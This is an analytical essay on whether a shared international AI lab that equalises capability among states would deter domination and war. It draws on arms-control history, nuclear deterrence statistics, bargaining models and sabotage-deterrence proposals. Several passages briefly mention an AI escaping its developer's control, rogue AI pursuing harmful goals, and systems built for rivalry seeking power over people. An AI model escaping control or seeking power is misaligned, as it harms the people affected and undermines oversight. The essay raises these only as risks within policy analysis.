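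The negotiators did find ways to deal with things they couldn't see. Once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 32%, which made it harder to replace a small missile with a big one. The Soviet Union also gave up the SS-16 missile because it shared parts with a shorter-range missile and the Americans might not have been able to tell the two apart.

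The Senate never ratified SALT II, mainly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan rather than a problem with counting. After the invasion, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate. Both governments said they would keep to the limits anyway, but Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and abandoned the limits in 1986.

Despite the arguments over essential equivalence, Paul Nitze, who had been a member of the American delegation, argued in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism* that it was not very difficult to tell rough parity from real superiority or inferiority. In his view, the United States had clearly been superior in the early 1960s, and the two sides had been roughly equal in 1969, 1972 and 1974. He held this view even though he was one of the harshest critics of Soviet conduct in the talks and called missile accuracy "inherently unverifiable".

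### What carries over to AI

Nitze's point probably holds for AI today. Nobody needs a precise benchmark to see that the United States has more AI capacity than Germany. A lab that aimed for parity would bring its members closer in capability, and the closer they were, the more measurement errors would matter. If the lab's estimates could be wrong by 50%, it could easily spot a member with five times the capacity of another, but it couldn't tell which of two similar members was ahead.

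Nuclear powers could tolerate such errors because they did not need equal arsenals to deter each other. The OSD Historical Office defines strategic parity as a condition in which each side could suffer a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. Nitze was willing to allow mobile missiles that the other side could count only roughly, since a few more hidden missiles would hardly change the threat to American silos. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar level beyond which more capability makes little difference. If it doesn't, a hidden advantage could still matter however much AI each side already had.

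SALT's counting rules would be partly useful. A lab could count every large data centre as if it were running the most efficient methods that any member was known to have, as the negotiators counted every missile of a given type as MIRVed. But engineers can test a new training method inside an ordinary data centre without anyone outside noticing. A new missile, by contrast, needs flight tests, which other countries can watch, and SALT II forbade the two sides from hiding test data if that would impede verification.

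The cruiser race is a more direct warning. If a lab equalised the compute that its members used for training, they could still compete by buying chips to run models, keeping better algorithms to themselves or building more drones. The lab could add limits as these problems appeared, but the naval powers took eight years to agree on limits for cruisers, and SALT II was meant to last about six and a half years. A large gap could open in less time than that. If A and B started level, and A's capacity doubled each year while B's tripled, B would have more than eleven times as much as A after six years.

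A shared lab would have some advantages over both treaties. The treaties could only hold the stronger powers back, whereas a lab could also help the weaker ones by giving them its latest models, training their engineers or lending them computing time. It would know what its own models could do and how many copies each member was running on the lab's servers. It would have to guess only about what members did elsewhere.

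Capabilities would be easier to compare if members agreed to train frontier models only in the shared lab, as MAGIC and Forethought's plan would require. Inspectors would then look for large training runs outside the lab instead of judging which of two national programmes was better. They might still miss a run for a while, and the delay would affect how much a member could gain by cheating. Chips that reported how their owners used them could shorten the delay. But a ban on large training runs outside the lab would do little to stop members from improving a model the lab had already given them, or from buying more chips to run it.

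## The argument that parity deters domination

The main security argument for parity is that states with equal AI cannot dominate one another and so have less reason to fight. It has four premises:

1. A lead in advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others.
2. Rivals who foresee this have reason to attack or sabotage the leader first.
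3. Equal capability removes both the leader's temptation to dominate and its rivals' fear of domination.
4. A shared lab can supply equal capability.

Leaders might attack because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a lead in AI would be decisive. A shared lab could therefore make war less likely by weakening that belief, even if it didn't change who would win.

### Could a lead be decisive?

People who expect a decisive advantage usually expect it to come from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They often expect superintelligence to come from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next one faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that speed, a state that automated its research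 six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress in that time.

Many researchers think a speed-up of this size is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technological development would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for a lead to be decisive. Military capability must jump too fast for rivals to match or interrupt, and the leader must be able to defeat their nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman assume that AI will meet these conditions, without arguing that it will, because people who want the United States to race assume it. They then ask what follows.

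Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead in AI would let one state dominate another. They imagine numbered levels of AI capability, and suggest that a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. Large leads may also be hard to get, because a rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model weights. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level stops the best-resourced state attackers.

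They add that a rival could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. This is an awkward reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive, because the argument for parity predicts such attacks.

They reply to the intelligence-explosion argument that very fast progress makes the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI, and that a state can't dominate others with an AI it doesn't control. That is a good reason not to race, but it would hardly reassure a rival, because an AI that escaped American control could still do great harm to China.

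The political scientist James Fearon has a different objection, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities even after losing every battle, so a stronger army doesn't make it safe to invade. AI would change this only if it enabled either a first strike that destroyed practically all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

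A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. If a country has 60 launchers and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying all 60 is about 0.2%. If AI raises the attacker's chance against each launcher to 99%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 55%, which still leaves a 45% risk of nuclear retaliation. The defender could cut the attacker's chance of complete success to about 5% by building 240 more launchers.

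Missile defence faces similar countermeasures. Missiles can change course at random, and a country could smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory instead of firing them. Fearon also expects states to protect their command systems by cutting them off from outside networks.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that AI able to control people's minds would undo his argument. But he thinks that if we assume AI could have any power the laws of physics permit, we can no longer say anything useful about policy.

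Fearon's argument is reassuring mainly for countries that have nuclear weapons. Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, only the United States and Britain have them. Most of the others rely on an alliance with the United States, which protects them from other countries but not from the United States itself. An American lead that was not decisive against China might still be decisive against them. Fearon also expects that AI could help an attacker seize territory that a nuclear power values less than its own survival, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example.

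### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme similar to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind such a race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. China might see a limited attack by hackers or conventional missiles as safer than waiting, since the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. In a war game they cite, the states that were behind in the race regularly attacked the leader.

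Secrecy would not solve this problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, the United States won't keep its lead. If they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might still avoid a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
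- China might not know how close the United States was. But a project of this size would be very hard to hide.
- China might think it could win. But then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

Leaders who fear a rival may accept even a very large danger. In one example, American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for them as losing control of their own, they will build it.

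Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, so they think states could still avoid it. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, since 10 is better than 2, and race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 is better than 0. This result depends on how bad winning would be for the winner. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's version, a state that races alone does as well as it would if both held back, so it has less reason to hold back.

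A rival might not attack. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work and then put the results to better use. It would then want to spy on those companies, and attacking them would defeat the purpose. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless.

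But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If leaders could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, they might take similar risks. So the danger of attack probably grows as the technology gets closer. A shared lab that opened only after leaders were frightened might be too late.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

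Suppose the United States began an all-out attempt to automate AI research and reach superintelligence. China might learn of this from spies, or from satellite pictures of new data centres. It could respond with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments expect this response, neither has much reason to make such an attempt.

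Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make this arrangement more stable. Governments would state in advance which actions would lead to which kinds of attack. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let inspectors check what their rivals were doing.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not require rivals to be equal. Hendrycks and colleagues argue only that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If threats of sabotage work, rivals should advance at a similar pace, because any country that got too far ahead would risk being sabotaged. The United States could still have about seven times as much compute as China. MAIM also does not protect a small country that has neither good AI nor the means to sabotage anyone else's.

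AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* stresses that under MAD, a government threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM, it threatens sabotage before a rival achieves superintelligence. A government relying on MAIM would have to judge how close its rival was, and the point of no return might become clear only afterwards. The government could lose everything by acting too late, or start a war over an ordinary commercial model by acting too early.

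Sabotage might also fail, as Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few cyberattacks have had a severe effect even in wartime, and that a leading AI project could use its own models to find and fix flaws in its defences. If hackers and spies couldn't stop the project, a rival's only remaining option would be a missile strike. A government that struck an ordinary data centre, mistaking it for the one training a superintelligence, could cause a nuclear war.

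Even if MAIM worked at first, it might not last. Large data centres are easy to find and attack, but if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years. It could run in an ordinary data centre, where a rival might never find it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that states under constant threat would build AI systems to gain power over their rivals, and that such systems might be more likely to seek power over people in general. But a delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe. They are unsure whether MAIM would make nuclear war more or less likely overall, because a race without it would be dangerous too.

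Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway. If they are right, governments can't avoid such threats, but they can try to make them more predictable.

### Does MAIM need a shared lab?

If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) worked as planned, the United States and China would not need a parity lab to protect them from each other, because each could stop the other's bid for dominance without having equally good AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a "CERN for AI" as one form of a strategy to monopolise the technology. A lab run by the United States and its allies could look much the same to Beijing as a solely American project and attract the same attacks.

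A lab that included the United States and China might help with MAIM's hardest problem. Chinese engineers who worked there would know what it was training and how quickly the models were improving. They would be less likely to raise a false alarm, and a sudden push towards superintelligence inside the lab would be harder to hide from them. This would require good access to information, but not equal capability between the two countries. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible end to the stand-off in which several states supervise a slow automation of AI research.

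A parity lab could also make MAIM harder to maintain. If it taught 20 countries to build frontier AI, each would have 19 possible offenders to watch instead of one or two. Sharing know-how equally would worsen this problem more than sharing access equally, because a country that could only use the lab's models over the internet would find it harder to start a secret project.

### Would equality remove the temptation and the fear?

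If two states have equally good AI for attack and defence, neither can be confident of beating the other. A state that wanted to dominate its rival would be unlikely to succeed, and the rival would have less reason to strike first.

Nuclear history gives some support to the idea that states are safer when neither can disarm the other. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentive for a first strike by prioritizing weapons that could survive one. Katzke and Futerman find a similar idea in Chinese writing on "asymmetric strategic stability", in which two powers remain vulnerable to each other. But as the word "asymmetric" suggests, the two powers' arsenals don't have to be equal.

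Equality today would also not stop a state from fearing what might happen next month. If two equal states could both start an intelligence explosion, each would worry that the other might start first. If the explosion sped up progress tenfold, a one-month head start would be worth ten months of ordinary progress. And if AI made attack much easier than defence, both states might be tempted to attack because whoever went first would win. Bargaining theories of why states fight instead of settling their disputes give further reasons to doubt that equal power brings peace. Some formal models also suggest that close competitors take more risks.

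A supporter of parity could answer that the members of a shared lab would decide together when to automate research. This would make a sudden start less likely, but the protection would come mainly from shared control and inspection rather than from parity. If the United States and China could each be sure that the other had not started, they could be willing to wait even with very different amounts of AI.

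Parity would be more useful if the agreement broke down. A member with equal models, chips and know-how would not start from behind, while one that had accepted a fixed disadvantage would have to catch up with a rival that no longer had to wait for it. So parity may work best as insurance, and states would be willing to give up more for it if they doubted the agreement would last.

### Having enough to deter

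A weaker state doesn't have to match its rival. It only needs to make domination cost more than it is worth. Let *G* be what the stronger state would gain by dominating it, *C* the damage that the weaker state could do in return, and *p* the chance that its retaliation would succeed. A rational attacker should hold back if:

*p* × *C* > *G*

If the gain is worth 100 and the loss from retaliation (*C*) would be 1,000, a probability of retaliation (*p*) just over 10% is enough to deter. Whether the two states have equal forces matters only to the extent that the stronger one can use its forces to reduce *p* or *C*.

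Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, a tiny economy, and thousands fewer nuclear warheads than the United States. Yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome may be willing to take greater risks.

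Better AI could still help the stronger state find the weaker one's missiles or break into its command systems. The weaker state might therefore need good AI to protect its ability to retaliate, but perhaps not as much as its rival has. In the earlier example, A could run 750,000 copies of a shared model and C could run 100,000. If C needed 50,000 copies to guard its military networks, it would already have enough. Equal quotas would give it another 233,000 copies that it wouldn't need for this purpose.

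The answer changes if the amount of AI needed for defence depends on how much the attacker has. Suppose C needed one copy for defence for every three that A could use to attack. C would then need 250,000 copies, which is much closer to the 333,000 it would receive under equal quotas. If A doubled its capacity, C would need 500,000. Nobody yet knows how AI will change the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace, so founders can't set a safe minimum once and leave it unchanged.

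Some states can deter domination without much AI of their own. Countries that make equipment for chip factories could stop supplying a member that tried to dominate the rest. Losing that supply would hurt a member that still needed to expand its data centres, but the threat would be much weaker against one that already had a decisive lead.

Being able to deter an invasion also doesn't give a country an equal say in how other people use AI, or an equal share of the income from it. A poor country might be safe from conquest and still depend on foreign companies for its banks and hospitals. A founder who cares mainly about fairness therefore has a strong reason to want more than sufficiency.

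Deterrence of either kind is less useful against people who have no territory or cities to lose. Fearon thinks the greater danger from AGI is that it will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda that undermines trust. Equal capability between states would not deter these groups. If a lab sent the weights of its best model to every member, the groups would also have more places to steal it from.

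### What a shared lab could add

Mueller writes that a state can prevent attacks on its AI projects by protecting them, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rival. Protection can be expensive because an attacker needs to find only one weak point, and threats work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. The introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives technology sharing as an example of reassurance. This kind of reassurance is probably the best argument that a shared lab could prevent an attack, because a government has less reason to sabotage a lab if its own engineers work there and it expects to receive the next model.

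But sharing the next model gives members only parity of access. A government worried about being attacked with AI might not be satisfied with a licence to use the same model as an enemy that could run seven times as many copies. It might prefer the right to inspect that enemy's data centres.

A lab in one place would also be a tempting target. Katzke and Futerman warn that tight security could concentrate an American project so much that a rival could destroy it in a single attack. The same would be true of an international project with all its data centres in one country. Membership would reassure the states inside the lab but not those outside, which would see several powerful countries combining their money and engineers.

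Rendall and colleagues expect an international AI monopoly to face some of the same obstacles as the plans for atomic energy that the United States put forward in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The United States wanted inspections and controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. A parity lab could face a similar dispute if the leading state wanted to inspect the others before sharing its best models, and they wanted the models before opening their data centres.

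### A network of labs

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes a network of labs instead of a single one. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants democracies to fund independent, nonprofit labs. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, meaning AI systems that pursue harmful goals. The labs would share progress with one another but keep the most sensitive work secret from the public. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing resources.

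Bengio argues that no single lab or country should have the most advanced AI to itself. If one member stopped being a democracy, or one lab accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have "comparable AI power to maintain a balance". He also thinks several groups trying different approaches would make faster progress than one. The labs' rules would forbid them from using AI to seek military or economic dominance, because that could start an arms race.

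The balance would depend on how much compute each lab had. If five labs had equal capacity and one went wrong, the other four together would have four times its capacity. But if one lab had ten times as much as each of the others, it would have two and a half times their combined capacity. The network would need to stop any lab from outgrowing the rest combined, but it would not need exact parity. Pooled computing could help if the umbrella organisation controlled it, though the organisation would then become a new single point of failure.

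Sharing progress could also spread mistakes. If all five labs used the same flawed training method, they might all create AI systems with the same dangerous goals, and none would be a reliable check on the others. The labs could reduce this risk by keeping some of their methods different, but they would then give up part of the benefit of sharing, and one of them might move ahead.

The network would do less to prevent a war between the United States and China. Bengio proposes it for a group of democracies, so it would exclude China. China would have to trust that the member governments would never take over the labs and use their AI for military purposes. In a more recent interview, published by Transformer as *Yoshua Bengio*, he says countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, and compares it to how they have managed nuclear risks. Such an agreement could include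 China without making it an equal member of the network, for example by letting Chinese inspectors check that the labs were keeping to their mission.

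## Whether equal power keeps states at peace

Political scientists have long argued about whether equal power prevents war. Balance-of-power theorists think it does, because two states of similar strength can't be confident of beating each other and so moderate their demands. Quincy Wright, one of these theorists, expected "great instability" between two states unless they were nearly equal or had a border that was hard to cross (quoted in Powell 1996, *Stability and the Distribution of Power*).

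Other theorists expect peace when one state is much stronger than the rest. A. F. K. Organski argued that the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting, while the weaker side would be foolish to start a war it would lose. Organski, later with Jacek Kugler, developed power-transition theory, which holds that the danger of war is greatest when a rising state that dislikes the existing international order draws level with the state that leads it. A rising state that is content with the order may pose no danger. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war.

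These theories imply opposite policies for a lab's founders. A balance-of-power theorist would raise the weaker members to the level of the strongest, while a power-transition theorist would keep the leader well ahead, or at least make sure that the members catching up were satisfied with what they had.

Powell points out that a shift in power has two effects. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, which makes war less likely. But its rival knows this and demands more, which makes war more likely. Each school had emphasised one effect without showing which was larger.

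### Why states don't just make a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two equal states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each. Both would do better with any split that gave each of them more than 40, such as 50–50. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) finds two convincing reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

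One reason states go to war is that they have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it struck at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. Russia therefore refused to compromise, expecting Japan to settle for less.

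A government with a secret advantage in AI would have the same difficulty, since proving it had a better training method could mean revealing the method. Sarah Kreps argues, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the main danger from AGI is a long period before it arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. Parity would not remove this danger, since two states of similar strength can each believe they are ahead.

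Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. States have no authority above them that can force them to keep their promises, so a state may reject a good settlement because it expects its rival to break it later. This can happen even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

Two equal states can have this problem if attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 65% chance of winning, and war costs each side a tenth of what is at stake. Each state would then need at least 55% of the stakes to prefer peace, and they can't both have that much. Fearon doubts that the advantage has ever been large enough to cause a war by itself. Even in 1914, when many European leaders believed strongly in attacking first, they did not reason this way. He thinks it more likely that such an advantage leaves fewer acceptable settlements, and so makes other disputes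 harder to resolve.

### Matching power and benefits

Powell's model concerns two states that divide something between them, such as territory, and can bargain over it or fight. A state has a share *q* of the benefits, a chance *p* of winning a war, and a cost *c* of fighting. In the simplest version, it prefers war to the existing division if:

*p* − *c* > *q*

Suppose a weak state has 0.2 of the benefits, and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each side. The table shows what happens when a lab, or anything else, makes the weak state as strong as its rival.

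| Situation of the weaker state | Chance of winning | Value of war | Share of benefits | Prefers peace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it catches up | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| After it catches up | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| After it also gets a larger share | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes, just |

The richer state would do better to hand over the extra 0.2 than to fight, because it would keep 0.6 of the benefits, while a war would now be worth only 0.4 to it. If both states knew all these numbers, the richer state would offer just enough to avoid a war and the other would accept. In Powell's model, states with full information never fight, whatever the distribution of power between them.

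They may fight if the richer state doesn't know how much a war would cost its rival. A generous offer would keep the peace but might give away more than necessary, so the richer state may make a smaller one and accept some risk. Powell calculates this risk for the case in which each state thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *d* is the gap between a state's chance of winning and its share of the benefits, the probability of war is:

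*d* − *d*²

A state with a 20% chance of winning a war and 20% of the benefits will not fight. If its chance of winning rises to 50% and its share of the benefits stays the same, the probability of war is 21%. If its share also rises to 50%, the probability falls back to zero. Once the gap between a state's chance of winning and its share reaches 50 percentage points, the probability of war stays at 25%.

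These percentages depend on what the states believe about each other's costs. But Powell shows that, under a wide range of assumptions, war is least likely when each state's share of power matches its share of the benefits, provided neither state enjoys taking risks. Equal power is therefore safest only when the two states also have equal benefits.

The same reasoning applies to sharing benefits equally among unequal members. If a state has an 80% chance of winning all the benefits in a war, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 10% of them, it can expect 70% from war and would be dissatisfied with half. A lab that divided its income equally but left one member with most of the chips could create this mismatch, although few governments would start a war over licence fees alone. States also care about security, influence and territory, such as Taiwan in China's case. A lab could offer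 a member a larger share of its income, but it could not redistribute most of these other benefits.

Other models produce different results. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state seizes something and the other must accept this or fight, and the probability of war doesn't depend on the distribution of power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found that war was least likely when power was uneven, but their model took each state's demands as given. Powell's result comes from letting states choose their demands, which seems more realistic for governments that negotiate over several rounds.

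Powell also assumes that a settlement does not change how strong each side is, which fits AI badly. If the leading member of a lab gave another member chips to satisfy it, the chips would make the recipient stronger, and it could then demand more. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

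According to Fearon, a transfer's effect on military strength prevents a settlement only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in that strength. A lab could transfer money or computing time in small amounts and stop if the recipient asked for too much. It couldn't do this with model weights, since half a set of weights is useless and a member that has the whole set can keep it. Money would therefore be safer compensation than weights, although a government can eventually use it to buy chips.

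### Statistics on parity and war

Studies of past wars have not settled the dispute between the two schools. Powell lists several that contradict one another:

- Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found that an even distribution of power was more stable.
- Woosang Kim and William Moul found the opposite.
- J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that an even distribution was more stable in the nineteenth century and less stable in the twentieth.
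- Zeev Maoz, and separately Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman, found no significant relationship.
- Edward Mansfield found that war was least likely when power was either very even or very uneven.

Powell thinks these studies may disagree because they generally took no account of who had the benefits. Two equal powers would look like evidence for parity if both were content, and like evidence against it if they had a grievance. The average would then depend on which kind of pair was more common in the period studied. This is plausible but difficult to test, because Powell has no good way to measure how satisfied a state is.

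*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) examines which factors were associated with war across every pair of states from 1816 to 1965. When Bremer looked at each factor separately, states of roughly equal power were more likely to go to war with each other. When he considered all the factors together, being neighbours mattered most, followed by the lack of an alliance, of an advanced economy and of democracy. The absence of an overwhelmingly stronger side ranked fifth, ahead only of the presence of a major power.

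Bremer's result gives some support to the idea that a very large lead prevents war. It does not show that exact parity is more dangerous than a moderate lead, since a state with twice its neighbour's strength may not count as overwhelmingly stronger. The result also suggests that the lab's founders should pay more attention to which states join than to whether those states are equal, because two neighbours with no alliance are more likely to go to war than two allies on different continents.

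The absence of war is also an incomplete measure of success. A weak state may avoid war by giving a strong one whatever it wants, which would count as peace in the statistics but would not satisfy founders who want to prevent domination.

Weak states do not always give in. Steward, an American officer at the Air War College, reports in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* that weaker countries started more than a third of the major conflicts of the twentieth century. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is an example. That share is hard to explain if weakness reliably makes states cautious, although stronger countries presumably started most of the other conflicts.

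Applying any of these results to AI requires some guesswork about how to measure power. Researchers have often used an index that combines population, industrial production and military resources. *The Balance of Power and War* describes a newer measure by Carroll and Kenkel, who use the parts of this index to estimate the chance that one country would defeat another. Their estimate is much closer to what Powell means by power. *The Balance of Power and War* finds that the various measures are strongly correlated, so the choice between them probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement. But an index based on steel production and the size of armies would miss a sudden improvement in a country's AI.

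### Nuclear symmetry

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because a single technology can give a weak state some of the protection that a strong one has. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, with one observation per pair per year. Pairs with one nuclear power were more likely to have military disputes and wars than pairs with none. When both had nuclear weapons, the odds of war fell sharply.

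Pairs of nuclear powers were estimated to be about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than pairs without nuclear weapons. Steward gives the 95% confidence interval as 893,000 to 8.5 million.

Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis with Rauchhaus's data and code and found that a computational error had exaggerated the effect by a factor of several million. Steward explains that the data contained no war between two nuclear powers, which makes ordinary statistical methods unreliable. Similarly, ten coin tosses without heads are some evidence that the coin favors tails, but they don't show that tails is millions of times more likely. Bell and Miller used Firth logit, which keeps estimates from becoming absurdly large when an event never occurs in one group.

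The results depend heavily on the 1999 Kargil conflict, which India and Pakistan fought shortly after both tested nuclear weapons. According to Steward, a difference of only about 100 battlefield deaths determines whether Kargil counts as a war. The table gives the odds of war for pairs of states without nuclear weapons, relative to pairs in which both have them.

| Treatment of Kargil | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
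|---|---|---|
| Not counted as a war | 1.6 | 0.09 to 30 |
| Counted as a war | 0.47 | 0.08 to 3.0 |

Nuclear pairs look somewhat more peaceful if Kargil is not counted as a war, and about twice as warlike if it is. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) concludes that nuclear pairs are not significantly less likely to fight wars. This does not show that nuclear weapons have no effect, since one of the intervals is wide enough to allow for them making war 30 times less likely. Bell and Miller accept that nuclear weapons may deter wars of conquest.

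They also point out that most nuclear powers have other reasons not to fight each other. Many are far apart, and a war between two great powers would be terribly expensive even without nuclear weapons. An AI lab might similarly get credit for a peace its members would have kept anyway.

Bell and Miller found that when only one of two states has nuclear weapons, the pair has more low-level conflict but not more war. They think nuclear powers expand their interests and get into disputes with countries they had not fought before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data and found this effect less robust than they had claimed, but found that other states are less likely to target a nuclear power in a military dispute. This supports giving a vulnerable state some means of deterrence, but it does not show that the state needs as much as its rivals have.

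Deterring a major war may also make smaller conflicts more common. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer using limited force. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. Rauchhaus found support for it, but Bell and Miller found little after accounting for how often the two states had fought before getting nuclear weapons.

More recent work gives the paradox some support. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) compares nuclear powers with one another rather than with other states. In its formal model, conventional war is much less likely when either side has an incentive to launch its nuclear weapons first. A stable balance, in which neither side has that incentive, therefore makes conventional war more likely. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) argues that earlier studies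 got mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, and finds that pairs of nuclear powers are significantly more likely to engage in it.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war between India and Pakistan since 1998. But the two countries have fought the Kargil conflict and had military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. India's responses to terrorism grew more intense over the last three crises, and Pakistan responded more forcefully in 2025 than in 2019. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* formally models conventional war under nuclear risk and predicts that states will sometimes show restraint and at other times act more aggressively than they would without the risk.

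Lab members with equally good AI might behave similarly, avoiding open war but hacking each other's companies or arming opposing sides in a civil war. The lab could respond by limiting how members use its models, though it would have trouble enforcing these limits on members that ran the models on their own chips.

### Nuclear superiority

Scholars also disagree about whether a state benefits from having more nuclear weapons than a rival that already has enough to retaliate. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, argues that it does. In his view, two nuclear powers in a crisis compete in their willingness to risk war, and the one that would suffer less in a nuclear exchange can take more risk. In a 2013 study of 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises, Kroenig found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way.

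Bell and Miller cite Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who find that acquiring nuclear weapons does little to help a state coerce others. Bell and Miller also cite Vipin Narang, who argues that the weapons' deterrent effect depends on how a state organises its nuclear forces. A state that wants to deter a conventional attack has to organise its forces for that purpose, as Pakistan does.

These findings are more compatible than they seem. A nuclear arsenal could be nearly useless for making demands and still help a state hold firm in a crisis. Nuclear crises are also rare, and the side with the larger arsenal often had other advantages. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had many more warheads than the Soviet Union, but it also had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba and secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey. It is hard to say how much the extra warheads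 contributed to the outcome.

If Kroenig is right, even a lead in AI far too small to be decisive could give a state an advantage in every crisis. Weaker members of a lab would then have reason to want parity, since being able to retaliate would not stop a stronger rival from winning better terms in negotiations. If the critics are right, weaker members that could already retaliate would gain much less from closing the rest of the gap.

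### The danger of catching up

A lab that lifts its weaker members to parity shifts power among them, and the commitment problem is most serious during such a shift. The states that are catching up may later make demands they cannot make today. The leading state knows this and may prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

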